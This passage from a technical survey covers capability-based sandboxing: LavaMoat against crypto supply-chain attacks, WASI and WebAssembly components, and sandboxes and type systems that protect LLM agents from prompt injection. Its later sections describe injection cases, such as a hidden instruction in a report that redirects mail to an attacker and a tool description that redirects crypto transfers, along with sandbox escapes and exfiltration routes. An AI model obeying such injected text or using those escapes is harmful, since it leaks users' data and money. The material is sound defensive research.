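Obici's test is good evidence that LavaMoat stops this kind of attack, though his firm, OtterSec, had been paid to audit part of LavaMoat. The attackers stole only about $1,000 in two days, but this does not show that LavaMoat worked in practice, because Obici does not say how many of the targeted applications used it.

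### Which thefts LavaMoat would stop

*Software supply chain attacks on crypto and web3* (Monperrus, 2022, since updated) lists such attacks. The table applies LavaMoat's rules to several of them and to a theft from users of the AdsPower browser. The result for chalk comes from a test, and the rest follow from how LavaMoat works.

| Attack | What the attacker changed | Would package policies stop it? |
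|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | A general package for handling data | Probably |
| Ledger Connect Kit, 2023 | A package that connects websites to wallets | Probably not |
| Solana web3.js, 2024 | A package that handles private keys and contacts the network | Probably not |
| AdsPower, January 2025 | Whole wallet extensions | No |
| Bybit, February 2025 | The JavaScript on a website for approving transactions | No, if the attacker could replace all of it |
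| chalk, September 2025 | A package that colours text | Yes |
| Trust Wallet, December 2025 | A whole wallet extension | No |

LavaMoat works best when the compromised package needed little authority. The event-stream package, for example, had no good reason to access a wallet. Miller wrote a post titled "POLA Would Have Prevented the Event-Stream Incident", listed in Google Groups' *Google Caja Discuss*. POLA is the principle of least authority, another name for least privilege.

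The Solana package is a much harder case. Programs use it to handle private keys and to contact the Solana network, so a practical policy has to allow both, and a thief needs nothing more. The malicious versions were available for about five hours, and one estimate put the losses at $130,000. A policy could have prevented the theft by giving the package an object that contacts only approved servers instead of unrestricted `fetch`.

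The attacker who robbed Trust Wallet users in December 2025 had stolen the authority to publish the application. According to The Hacker News, the company believes malware in its developers' tools exposed a key for uploading its extension to the Chrome Web Store. On 24 December the attacker used the key to bypass the company's review and publish a version that sent users' recovery phrases to a server. The attacker took about $8.5 million from 2,520 wallet addresses.

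LavaMoat could not have prevented that final step, whatever protection Trust Wallet's own version contained, because the attacker chose what went into the malicious version. A separate LavaMoat tool, which blocks packages' installation scripts unless the developer approves them, might have helped earlier. If the malware reached the developers' machines through such a script, the tool could have stopped it from stealing the key. The AdsPower thieves also replaced entire extensions, and Luker (2025), in *MetaMask Security Report*, puts the losses at more than $3 million.

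Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost $1.5 billion, far more than the victims of the other attacks in the table. Its staff approved transactions through a website run by the company Safe. Monperrus writes in his list that the attacker broke into a Safe developer's cloud account and uploaded malicious JavaScript, but in his 2025 paper he attributes the attack to a compromised dependency. LavaMoat's package policies might have helped against a bad dependency, but not against somebody who could replace the website's code along with its policies. The account in the list is more specific, so LavaMoat would probably have failed here too.

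### Ways around LavaMoat

Researchers have also found ways for a malicious package to escape LavaMoat's restrictions. Halltari and Obici, in *Supply chain attacks*, describe a weakness in how LavaMoat combined packages into one file. It wrapped each package in code that enforced the policy, but altered the package's text after an earlier tool had checked its syntax. A package could use that alteration to break out of the wrapper. MetaMask released a fix in under two days that checked the syntax again after the alteration.

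Code in a web page can also bypass LavaMoat by creating a new window or frame, which comes with fresh copies of the functions that LavaMoat has removed. MetaMask's wallet uses a companion tool, Snow, to intercept the functions that create frames and extend the restrictions to each new one. Halltari and Obici found an old browser function that Snow did not intercept. MetaMask responded by proposing that browsers provide this protection themselves, because a library would have to cover every such function.

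Together, the two bypasses could have let a compromised package read MetaMask's encrypted keys from storage. OtterSec found more vulnerabilities in late 2024, when it audited the version of LavaMoat for webpack, a tool for combining packages.

SES had a flaw in 2023 that resembled Caja's in 2017. Code in a compartment could load modules with the host program's authority by using a form of JavaScript's import feature that SES did not recognise. OSV's *CVE-2023-39532* notes that a web page's ordinary security policy would probably have limited the damage, since it can restrict where the page loads code from. The maintainers released corrected versions, but as with Caja, new JavaScript syntax or an unusual use of existing syntax can still give code authority that the sandbox's designers did not expect.

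### Who uses it, and who chose another sandbox

MetaMask and Agoric are the clearest examples of Hardened JavaScript in use. Both handle money, and a single malicious package can cause an irreversible loss, so they have an unusually strong reason to accept its drawbacks. LavaMoat also takes continued effort to maintain. In January 2025 Luker reported a major rewrite of the version for server programs, which MetaMask needed to support standard JavaScript modules.

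Figma, which makes browser-based design software, tried a closely related approach for its plug-ins in 2019. It used the Realms shim, a library that ran third-party code in the same JavaScript engine but with separate global variables. Researchers soon found ways for code to escape the shim. Figma then moved the plug-ins to QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine that it compiled to WebAssembly and ran inside the browser. A plug-in running in QuickJS has no direct references to the browser's objects, so Figma's programmers have to provide each function it needs.

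Salesforce's business software can show components from several suppliers on one page. The company worked on SES with Agoric for a time. Its Lightning Locker system gave components restricted substitutes for the page's objects, which caused trouble for some ordinary JavaScript libraries. Salesforce later introduced Lightning Web Security, which runs each supplier's components in a separate JavaScript environment and changes how certain browser functions behave where they would otherwise be unsafe.

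Google, Figma and Salesforce all moved towards stronger separation between environments. This suits plug-ins and gadgets, which have a fairly clear boundary with the application around them. Such separation would be much harder to use between the packages inside a wallet, because they constantly call one another and exchange objects and functions. LavaMoat can leave those calls largely unchanged, which is the main practical reason for developers to accept the difficulty of securing a shared JavaScript environment.

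## WebAssembly's system interface and component model

Figma's plug-ins run inside WebAssembly, an instruction set for an imaginary processor. Compilers for C, Rust, Go and other languages can produce these instructions, and a program called a runtime translates them for the real machine. Browsers have built-in runtimes, and others, such as Wasmtime, run programs outside the browser. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) gives those programs a standard way to use files, networks and clocks. WASI's designers had an advantage over those of Caja and Hardened JavaScript, because WebAssembly code has no ambient authority to remove.

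### Imports

A WebAssembly module, the compiled form of a program or library, can do arithmetic, call its own functions, and read and write its own block of memory. It has no instruction for opening a file or making a system call. To do these things or anything else outside its own memory, it must declare an import, a function that the host (the browser or runtime) supplies when it starts the module. A module that imports only a logging function can affect only its own memory and the log.

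Mozilla's *Standardizing WASI* (2019), which announced the project, warns that imports alone do not make a system secure, because a host can still supply every function with the user's full permissions. The announcement also explains why developers needed a standard. Emscripten, the first compiler for WebAssembly, imitated Unix functions in the browser using some JavaScript. Other runtimes then copied that JavaScript's internal functions to run the same modules, which Mozilla called "an emulation of an emulation".

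### Reading a file under WASI 0.1

Suppose a C program summarises sales reports. The operator wants it to use only the directory `/home/ana/reports`, which the program will know as `/data`. The program reads a report as follows:

1. Wasmtime opens the directory just before it starts the program, as a developer explained in a Bytecode Alliance (2021) chat. The directory becomes descriptor 3 in the program's table, because 0, 1 and 2 are for standard input and output. This is a preopened directory.
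2. The program's C library asks the runtime about descriptor 3, then 4, and so on until it reaches one that does not exist. It records that descriptor 3 stands for `/data`.
3. The program calls `open("/data/june.txt")`, as it would on Unix.
4. The library looks for the longest recorded directory name that matches the start of the path. It finds `/data` and splits the path into descriptor 3 and the relative name `june.txt`. If nothing matched, it would report that the file does not exist.
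5. The library calls `path_open`, a function that the runtime supplied as an import, with the descriptor, the relative name and the rights it wants.
6. Wasmtime finds the file inside the directory and returns a new descriptor, which the program uses to read the file.

The programmer wrote ordinary C and never handled a capability. The technique comes from `libpreopen`, which Anderson and colleagues wrote for Capsicum. Go's standard library does the same for Go programs (Go source code, 2023).

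In step 6, the runtime must ensure that the name does not lead outside the directory. WASI forbids absolute paths. It also forbids paths that leave the directory and come back, because a program could use them to find out which directories exist outside. A runtime can enforce this by opening one part of the path at a time. If a part is a symbolic link, the runtime adds the link's target to the parts still to be opened. If a part is "..", the runtime returns to the previous directory, or refuses the request if it is already in the starting directory.

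On Linux, a runtime can use `openat2()` to do much of the work of keeping a program's file lookups inside a permitted directory. The runtime makes the call from outside the sandbox, so a hijacked program cannot leave out the restriction, whereas a hijacked Unix program that makes the call itself could.

Hiding the descriptors makes confused deputies possible again. If somebody compiled Hardy's Tymshare compiler for WASI 0.1 and gave it one preopened directory for the user's files and another for SYSX, a user could still name the billing file as the debugging file. The library would choose the SYSX descriptor because it matched the name. The programmer could prevent this by rewriting that part of the compiler to call `openat()` with the user's directory.

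WASI 0.1 also does little to prevent the attack Mozilla cited to justify it, in which a library's new maintainer steals the user's files. When a compiler combines an application and its libraries into one module, they share memory and descriptors, so a malicious library can open whatever the application can.

### From CloudABI to WASI

Capsicum influenced WASI through CloudABI, a system interface by Ed Schouten. CloudABI removed every function that did not work in a sandbox. According to the FreeBSD Foundation's *Whats Going on With CloudABI* (2017), a program could not open files by absolute path and had to receive them as descriptors. When a programmer adapted existing code, the compiler reported forbidden operations as errors, whereas with Capsicum they show up only when the program runs. The interface was also small enough for other operating systems to implement.

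Nuxi, the project behind CloudABI, wrote that CloudABI "never got enough traction to be sustainable" and recommended WASI instead. *devel/cloudabi: Sunset all ports* (Engberg, 2024) proposed removing the CloudABI packages from FreeBSD because nobody had maintained the project since 2020.

Much of WASI 0.1 came directly from CloudABI, according to *WASI 0.2 Launched* (2024) by the Bytecode Alliance, the group that develops Wasmtime. The two interfaces had similar rules, but CloudABI offered developers security in return for porting their programs, while WebAssembly also let them compile a program once and run it on many kinds of machine. That portability probably helped WASI more than its treatment of capabilities did.

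### Components and handles

WASI 0.2 replaced modules with components. A component contains one or more modules and a description of its imports and exports in a language called WIT. Components do not share memory, so the runtime copies data from one to another. A set of imports and exports is called a world. This one describes a plug-in that resizes pictures:

```
world image-filter {
  export resize: func(image: list<u8>, width: u32) -> list<u8>;
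}
```

The world has no imports, so a malicious plug-in cannot read a file or contact a server. Unless the host started a fresh copy each time, the plug-in could remember one picture and hide it in the next, which the plug-in in the Joe-E picture viewer could not do. WASI.dev's *Security* points out that anyone can read a component's imports from the compiled file, so an operator doesn't need the source code to learn what the component might use.

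WASI's design principles distinguish two kinds of capability. A handle refers to a particular resource, such as an open file, and a component can get one only from the host or another component. A link-time capability is an imported function that needs no handle. The designers meant to use link-time capabilities sparingly, in cases where a component never needs to tell one resource from another.

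A component that summarises reports could export this function:

```
summarise: func(report: borrow<descriptor>) -> string;
```

The caller lends the summariser a handle for one open file and gets the handle back when the function returns. The summariser does not need a file name or a directory.

As on Fuchsia, a developer can also put a component between another component and the host, for instance to forward web requests only to a single server. The new component exports the function that the original imports, so the original needs no changes.

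### What changed in 0.2 and 0.3

The WASI Subgroup, part of the web standards body W3C, approved WASI 0.2 on 25 January 2024. This version included one world for command-line programs and another for handling web requests. Each component had to run its own event loop, the code that waits for events such as incoming data. Two components that both waited for data could not coordinate, so developers could not combine them.

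Version 0.3, which the subgroup approved in June 2026, gives that job to the host. The Bytecode Alliance explains that a component can now return a "stream" of data or a "future", which stands for a result that will arrive later. Both are handles, and passing one to another component transfers it completely, as sending a handle does on Zircon.

WASI 0.3 drops the network handle that a component had to pass in 0.2 whenever it connected to a server or looked up a name. Version 0.3 instead grants network access to the whole component, according to the Bytecode Alliance's *Migrating from WASI 0.2 to WASI 0.3*. This makes code shorter, and the host can still refuse or filter the import, but the programmer can no longer use the handle to give network access to only one part of a component.

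| Release | How a program gets authority | Support in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (announced 2019) | The runtime opens descriptors before the program starts | The widest among runtimes, though its developers now call it "legacy" |
| 0.2 (January 2024) | The host supplies imports, and handles identify files and networks | Most component toolchains |
| 0.3 (June 2026) | The same, but without a network handle | Wasmtime 46 and later by default, and experimentally in jco for Node.js |

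### Who uses each layer

A platform can support WebAssembly without supporting WASI, or WASI without supporting components. Figma's plug-ins, for example, need WebAssembly but get their functions from Figma's own code. The proxy-wasm interface, for plug-ins in network proxies and gateways, was also developed outside WASI. WASI.dev's *Releases* lists it at the earliest stage of the standards process, to be split into smaller proposals.

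WASI 0.1 has spread furthest on servers. WASI.dev's *Introduction* names nine runtimes that support some version of WASI, including WAMR for embedded devices. Fastly, which runs customers' programs on servers close to those customers' users, backed WASI in 2019 and had its own runtime. Cloudflare, which offers a similar service, showed developers how to compile a small Rust program for WASI, run it in Wasmtime and then publish the same file. WASI.dev reports that WASI 0.1 is widely used in production, but neither it nor the Bytecode Alliance gives a count of programs or users.

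Language support for components is less complete. The Rust Project's *Wasm Components*, a plan for 2026, listed Rust's WASI 0.3 target in tier 3, the lowest level of support, so programmers could not install it with Rust's standard tool. The project aimed to raise the target to tier 2 during the year. After WASI 0.3 came out, Rust programmers still needed a test version of the compiler because the linker in the stable version was too old.

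The standards are also unfinished. All six of WASI's main interfaces, including those for files and networks, have reached phase 3 of a five-phase process, and the subgroup has not yet defined the last two phases.

### The plan for component model 1.0

The Bytecode Alliance set out its plan for version 1.0 of the component model in 2026. It cannot declare that version until at least two browser engines support components directly. For now, a tool called jco translates components into ordinary WebAssembly and JavaScript for browsers. jco also adds a marker to the JavaScript so that browser makers can count how often people use components. The same method earlier helped make the case for WebAssembly.

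Browser makers have shown interest in components but have not committed to supporting them. Ryan Hunt of Mozilla found that one program that constantly changes a web page could run almost twice as fast if it called the browser directly instead of through JavaScript. Google's Chrome developers have opened a discussion about evaluating components.

Another change, planned for version 1.0 or a later release, would let a component mark an import as optional, so that an operator could refuse it and still run the program. This matters for least privilege because a component that uses its language's standard library may have to import all of the library's file and network functions, even if the program never calls them. The list of imports then overstates what the program needs.

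### The cost of calls between components

Components also add work to each call. Nick Fitzgerald, a Wasmtime developer, measured an overhead of roughly 3.5 times on calls between components, even when neither side had to wait. The overhead came from bookkeeping for tasks that might wait. The developers have removed part of this bookkeeping from the specification and plan to let the compiler eliminate most of the rest.

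Returning complex data is slow too. If a component returns a list of strings, the runtime calls the receiving component once for each string to reserve memory, then copies the string. Under the plan for 1.0, the receiver would get handles instead and copy only the strings it needed.

The Bytecode Alliance also claims that 0.3 can reduce the time for one web service to call another from milliseconds to nanoseconds. The longer time is for a request over a network and the shorter one is for a function call within one process, so most of the gain comes from putting the services in the same process. Components make this safer by keeping the services' memory separate. All these figures come from supporters of the component model. They cover only calls, so they are a poor guide to how fast a whole program starts or runs.

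### Flaws in the runtimes

A WebAssembly program depends on its runtime as a KeyKOS program depends on its kernel. In April 2026 Wasmtime's developers published 12 security advisories at once, three times as many as in all of 2025. They had found 11 of the flaws in three weeks with tools based on language models. The table sorts the flaws described in the Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026).

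| Where the flaw was | Advisories | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Winch, the newer compiler | 4 | Critical |
| Cranelift, the main compiler | 2 | Critical |
| Text passed between components | 3 | Moderate |
| Other values passed between components | 1 | Moderate |
| Memory reuse between programs | 1 | Low |
| Unrelated flaw, reported by a user | 1 | Low |

Both critical flaws could let a program escape the sandbox by accessing memory outside its own. Neither affected Cranelift on ordinary PC processors, the combination that most production systems have used. The developers had proved parts of Cranelift correct, but had not updated the model behind the proof after changing the compiler. When they updated it, the proof tools found one of the two flaws. As with seL4's cache fault, the proof did not cover what the code did.

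Mistakes in file access have been just as serious. In Wasmtime, a program could escape its preopened directory by using paths or symbolic links that ended in a slash. *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes*, an entry in RustSec's database of Rust software flaws, rates this 8.8 out of 10. The fix came after the April search, which had concentrated on the compilers and the core of the runtime. Other runtimes have mishandled symbolic links. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-38358* (2024) describes an escape in Wasmer, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-43853* (2025) describes one in WAMR on Windows.

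Two more flaws in Wasmtime let programs change files they should only have been able to read. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime-Wasi package* explains that a program could open such a file with an option that erases its contents, because the runtime did not treat erasing as writing. A program could also create a hard link, a second name for the same file, in another directory where it had permission to write, and then overwrite the file through that name. GitLab also lists two flaws in how Wasmtime renumbers descriptors, one of which let a program crash its host.

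These file flaws arose where a runtime translated WASI's rules into operations on a host that finds files by name. Of the 20 older entries, dated up to May 2025, in RustSec's *Advisories for package 'wasmtime'*, only one title concerns files, and most of the others concern compiler errors or memory management.

WASI.dev argues that WASI isolates programs better than operating systems typically do, because its limits apply regardless of what the host process is allowed to do. Those limits hold only while the runtime works correctly. A program that escapes the sandbox can use the authority of the runtime's process, which may include access to all the user's files. An operator who runs untrusted code therefore has good reason to confine the runtime too, for instance with Landlock or a virtual machine.

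### Too complex, or too close to Unix

Some programmers consider the component model needlessly complex. The Bytecode Alliance partly agrees. It plans to leave parts of the current design out of version 1.0 and wants to make components about as easy for a runtime to support as WASI 0.1. The complexity also harms security, since at least four of the April flaws were in code that passes values between components. WASI 0.1 is enough for an operator who wants to run one program with access to one directory.

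Without the component model, WebAssembly is not enough to safely combine mutually untrusted pieces of software. Two modules usually exchange text by giving one access to the other's memory, which a malicious module can then corrupt. Preventing this requires rules for copying data and transferring handles between languages that store them differently. The component model could be simpler, but it would still need these rules.

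The opposite complaint is that 0.1 copied too much from Unix. The Bytecode Alliance's history of WASI describes objections that an interface based on Unix would favour C, rely on raw pointers and raise the question of whether to include `fork`, which duplicates a running process. The objection to pointers was sound, and components address it. But 0.1 left out Unix's main sources of authority. It has no user accounts to check, and Go's WASI version of `chmod`, which normally changes a file's permissions, only checks that the file exists.

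For security, WASI's most important resemblance to Unix is in its C library, which lets programmers keep opening files by name. This made existing programs easy to port, and some developers have extended WASI 0.1 with threads and fuller networking to make it more like Unix. Programmers who switch to components can still compile an application and all its libraries into a single component, where a malicious library can use everything the component imports.

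## Running agent tools and generated code

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model call agent tools, which are functions or programs that read data or act outside the model. Many agents also run commands and code the model has just written. Nobody has reviewed this code, and the model may have written it after reading text from an untrusted source. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or tool result, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. The agent is then a confused deputy, because it uses the user's authority for the attacker.

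### How coding agents confine commands

Coding agents edit programs, install packages and run tests, often on a developer's own computer. An agent can ask the user to approve each risky command, but *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that people tire of these requests and stop paying attention to them.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run most commands in a sandbox without asking the user first. *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the user chooses which files and network domains commands may touch, and the operating system enforces the choice on each command and every program it starts. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. Bubblewrap sets up namespaces for ordinary users.

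By default, a command can read and change files in the current working directory but cannot change files elsewhere. It has no direct connection to the internet. According to Anthropic, it has to go through a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy checks each domain and asks the user about new ones.

The proxy checks the site's name but does not decrypt the traffic, so it cannot detect which account or page a command is using. If the user has approved a site that accepts uploads, a malicious command could send files to an attacker's account there. Odersky and colleagues cite a similar attack, in which a researcher extracted users' data through Anthropic's own file storage service.

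Local sockets are another possible way out of the sandbox. A command that can reach the socket of a powerful service, such as Docker, may be able to get that service to act outside the sandbox. On Linux, Claude Code can block these sockets with a seccomp filter, but Anthropic lists the filter as optional.

CodeBuddy Code, another coding agent, has a very similar sandbox. By default, commands run in it can read the whole computer except for certain denied directories, according to CodeBuddy. Any secrets stored outside those directories are therefore unprotected.

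Claude Code on the web, which runs the agent on Anthropic's computers, limits access to GitHub, a site that stores source code, more narrowly. The agent needs to send its changes there, but a GitHub token might let it alter much more than the task requires. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a service that checks that the agent is sending changes only to the configured branch, and then adds the token itself. This service works like the forwarding objects in a capability system, because the agent can use only a narrow part of the token's authority.

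For files and other sites, the sandbox is an ordinary privilege-reduction tool. All commands in it share the same authority, so a script from a newly installed package can use whatever the tests can.

### Giving generated code only chosen objects

An application can instead withhold the shell and run the model's code in a language runtime that supplies only certain objects. Cloudflare runs JavaScript in isolates, which are separate environments within one process. The developer gives the code "bindings", objects that represent resources such as databases, and can turn off general network access. The code can query a database through its binding without holding the password. Microsoft's Wassette runs agent tools as WebAssembly components, and each tool can reach only permitted files and network hosts.

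Suppose that Ben asks an agent to summarise a private report and email the summary to his colleague Ana. The agent first reads the report, and the model then writes the code for the next step:

```
const summary = await summarise(text);
await mail.send('ana@example.com', summary);
```

The report contains a hidden instruction to send the full text to an attacker. If the model follows it, it writes the attacker's address in place of Ana's. The table shows what the attacker could do under three arrangements. In the first, the agent runs shell commands in a sandbox like Claude Code's. Ben has approved his mail provider's site and given the agent his password for it.

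| What the attacker wants | Sandboxed shell | Objects for the report and for sending any mail | Objects for the report and for mail to Ana only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Ben's other files | Possible if the sandbox can read them | Blocked | Blocked |
| Upload the report to an unapproved site | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Email the report to the attacker | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Send Ana a false summary | Possible | Possible | Possible |

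Passing objects protects Ben's other files, but the report itself is no safer with the general mail object than in the sandboxed shell. The code legitimately holds both the report and the ability to send mail, which is all the attack requires.

The application can stop the theft by wrapping the mail object in one that can send only to Ana. It must create the wrapper from Ben's request before the model reads the report. If the model chose the recipient afterwards, the hidden instruction could influence the choice and make the wrapper useless.

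Even the narrow mail object does not guarantee an accurate summary. An attacker could make the model report a different bank account number, and Ana would receive it in a message that Ben had authorised.

### Keeping private text away from the planning model

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a research system that divides the work between two models. The first model writes a program for the task from Ben's request, without seeing the report. The second reads and summarises the report but has no tools. The first model takes Ana's address from Ben's request, so an instruction in the report cannot change the address.

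CaMeL also labels each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the labels before calling a tool. It calls these labels capabilities, but they are attached to data and do not by themselves give a program access to anything. Odersky and colleagues object that the labels disappear when a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text, which can happen when the user asks a follow-up question.

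Their own system, TACIT, checks the program before it runs. The agent writes its code in Scala with capture checking, the experimental feature that tracks capabilities in types. TACIT wraps private text in a type called `Classified`. Code can work on the text only by passing a function to `map`, and the compiler accepts the function only if it uses no capabilities:

```
val contract = readClassified("contract.txt")

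contract.map(text => text.length)         // accepted
contract.map(text => network.post(text))  // rejected
```

The compiler rejects the last line because the function uses the `network` capability. The first function can calculate the contract's length, but the result is also `Classified`.

Odersky and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises changes between confidential contracts:

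1. The agent's code requests the contracts and receives them wrapped.
2. It compares them using functions that hold no capabilities.
3. It passes the differences to a second, trusted model, which has no tools and keeps no record of earlier requests. That model's summary is also wrapped.
4. The code writes the summary to a protected file or prints it. The user sees the text, but the agent's main model sees only `Classified(****)`.

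This protects the contracts even from the company that runs the agent's main model. To email the summary, somebody would have to write a mail function that accepts wrapped text and sends it only to readers they choose to permit.

TACIT also prevents code from keeping a capability after its permitted use. For example, code can get access to a directory within one block, but the compiler rejects a program that returns the access from the block or stores it outside. Like Joe-E, TACIT bans reflection, and it does not let exceptions carry capabilities. As with KeyKOS's confinement, a program could still leak a little information through timing.

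### Attack results

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a directory of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections and added 11 direct requests for the secrets, for 131 trials per model. With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed a secret. Without it, Claude revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11.

The wrapper was designed to stop all these leaks, so the test mainly shows that the implementation worked. The results without it are more informative, because they show that protection then depended heavily on the model. With the wrapper, Sonnet completed 99.2 per cent of the ordinary tasks and MiniMax 90.0 per cent, so it did not prevent leaks simply by stopping the agents from working.

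The same group then built LACUNA (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which lets a running program call a model to write its next piece of code. The compiler checks each new piece against the variables, tools and capabilities available at that point, and accepts or rejects the whole piece before any of it runs. If the model writes code that subtracts 50 from an account balance but has a type error on the next line, the balance does not change. A Python agent would normally run the subtraction before reaching the error.

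Zhao and colleagues compared CaMeL, TACIT and LACUNA on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers hide instructions in tool results. The task columns show the percentage of tasks completed, and the last column gives the total number of successful attacks across all four areas.

| Model and system | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks out of 949 |
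|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8 | 53.8 | 48.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LACUNA | 63.2 | 56.3 | 42.9 | 63.6 | 7 |
| o4-mini, CaMeL | 62.5 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 | 1 |
| o4-mini, TACIT | 59.0 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 | 1 |
| o4-mini, LACUNA | 66.0 | 55.5 | 49.5 | 71.4 | 1 |

All three systems stopped nearly every attack. Zhao and colleagues say the successful attacks on LACUNA are consistent with its main limit, which is that it does not stop an attacker from misusing a capability the task legitimately needs.

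No system completed the most tasks in every area. CaMeL did best on workspace tasks with o4-mini but completed almost no travel tasks with Gemini. The CaMeL and TACIT figures come from those systems' own papers, so the conditions may have differed. The comparison also has no unprotected agent, so it does not show how many failures each defence caused.

### Can models write the required code?

Two other tests do compare agents with and without typed code, and their results differ. On τ²-bench, which simulates conversations with customers, Odersky and colleagues found that three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. The researchers attribute this to the clear types and the compiler's error messages. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7 per cent with TACIT and 43.3 per cent without it.

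LACUNA did much worse on a version of τ²-bench with 392 tasks. It solved 76.0 per cent using DeepSeek V4 Flash, while the ordinary agent solved 90.0 per cent. That 14-point difference would matter to anybody who had to deal with the failed requests, though Zhao and colleagues describe the result as "on par". The compiler rejected 22.4 per cent of the code that DeepSeek wrote for the retail tasks. It rejected 89 per cent of the code that a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote for telecommunications tasks.

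Zhao and colleagues suspect that models write Scala less well than Python because they were trained on less of it. LACUNA also requires more complicated programs than TACIT does, and the two tests used different models, so it is still unclear how much writing typed code reduces an agent's success. Both TACIT and LACUNA are research prototypes that depend on an experimental feature of Scala.

### Taking authority back

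An agent may need a file for one part of a task and have no reason to use it afterwards. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes PORTICO, a research system that gives coding agents handles it can later cancel. Suppose that a programmer wants to add a timeout setting to a program:

1. The agent starts with access to `src/api.py`, its test file and the command that runs the tests.
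2. It asks for `src/serialization.py`. A written "task contract" lists this file as available on request, so PORTICO issues handles for reading and writing it.
3. The agent edits the file through a handle.
4. PORTICO runs the tests. When they pass, it cancels the handles.
5. A later instruction leads the agent to use an old handle, and PORTICO refuses before the file changes.

The model cannot extend its access by outputting a statement that it is still working on the file, because PORTICO accepts only evidence from outside the model, such as test results or a person's approval. Cancelling a handle prevents further access to a file, but the model retains whatever it has already read.

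Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access but never withdrew it. In ten test runs, the agent tried to reread a file after finishing with it. PORTICO refused every time, and the other version always allowed it. In six other cases, a live model used a handle properly once and then received a malicious instruction to use it again. PORTICO blocked all six attempts to change files, alter the project's version history or send data over the network, while the other version allowed them all.

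These results follow almost directly from PORTICO's design. They show that it cancels access correctly, but they do not measure how often agents misuse old access in ordinary work.

The stricter control also made agents fail more often. On one set of programming tasks, PORTICO agents completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permissions. A version that could not grant extra access during a task completed 21 per cent. On real Python projects, PORTICO agents completed 31 of 42 runs, while agents using the version that never withdrew access completed all 42. Some contracts withdrew access too early, and some agents did not ask for it again.

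Somebody also has to write the contract, and if it grants too much, so does PORTICO. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether different people would write similar ones.

### Generating permissions for agent tools

Many agent tools are separate programs called MCP servers, after the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to find and call tools. An agent often starts these servers on the user's computer, where they run with the user's full authority. A tool for looking up places on a map may therefore be able to read the user's private keys.

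*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each server declare in a manifest what it needs to do, such as read files or use the network. When the agent starts the server, the user approves particular directories and websites, and AgentBound runs the server in a container that can access only those. The manifest's categories resemble Android's permissions more than capabilities, because "read files" does not specify which files.

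Few servers would have a manifest at first, so Bühler and colleagues used language models to generate manifests from the source code of 296 popular servers. They found that 83 per cent of the servers needed outgoing network access and 74 per cent needed to read files. The broad categories therefore do little to distinguish servers, and most of the protection comes from the particular sites and directories that the user approves.

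Bühler and colleagues report that 80.9 per cent of the generated manifests were correct, but this figure is based on few replies. They sent manifests to the maintainers of 96 servers. About 21 gave a clear verdict, and about 17 of those accepted the manifest. In a separate check of 48 servers, the generated manifest exactly matched one written by a researcher in 28 cases. Most of the errors were omissions, which would stop a server from working properly but would not give it too much authority.

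AgentBound blocked a malicious map server that tried to contact an address other than the real map service's. It did not block a time server whose description instructed the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another wallet. The time server needed no extra access, because a separate tool with legitimate authority made the transfers.

The container added 0.6 milliseconds or less to an average operation and a few tenths of a second to starting a server. AgentBound is a research system, and its published version fully controls only files, environment variables and network access.

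### Separate permissions for each stage

Ordinary sandboxes have trouble with a task like Ben's because one process needs private data, text that may contain an attack, and a way to communicate with the outside. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) acknowledge that no restriction on that single process can separate the three. Their Linux sandbox lets a developer divide the task into stages that each have their own permissions and pass data through a pipe.

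Ben's agent could read and summarise the report in a first stage that has no network access, then send the email in a second stage that has no access to the file. A hijacked first stage could not contact the attacker, but it could write the full report and the attacker's address into the pipe between the stages. The attack would still succeed if the second stage took the address from the pipe. The developer would also need a model that runs locally, since the first stage could not contact a hosted one.

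Sandlock can limit a program to particular servers, which neither Landlock nor seccomp filters can do alone. When the program tries to connect, the kernel pauses the call and notifies a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection, so another thread cannot change the address after the check.

Sandlock can also restrict which pages a program requests from a site. For encrypted connections, this works only if the program trusts a certificate that lets Sandlock read the traffic. Otherwise, Sandlock has the same weakness as Claude Code's proxy.

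Starting a program in Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds on the test computer, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same small command. That difference matters for an agent that runs dozens of commands a minute. Sandlock also passed ten simple tests of whether it correctly allowed or refused an operation, but Wang and Zheng do not report any attempts by skilled attackers to break out of it. Their evaluation is preliminary, and Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, the company that publishes Sandlock. They recommend a microVM for code from hostile strangers.

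### Shells, broad grants and legitimate authority

Coding agents are a difficult case for object capabilities because they depend on shells and packages. A command such as `npm install` downloads other people's code and may run it, and that code expects to find files and servers by name. Odersky and colleagues think their agent's slightly lower score on SWE-bench Lite may have come from tasks that suited a shell better than TACIT's typed functions.

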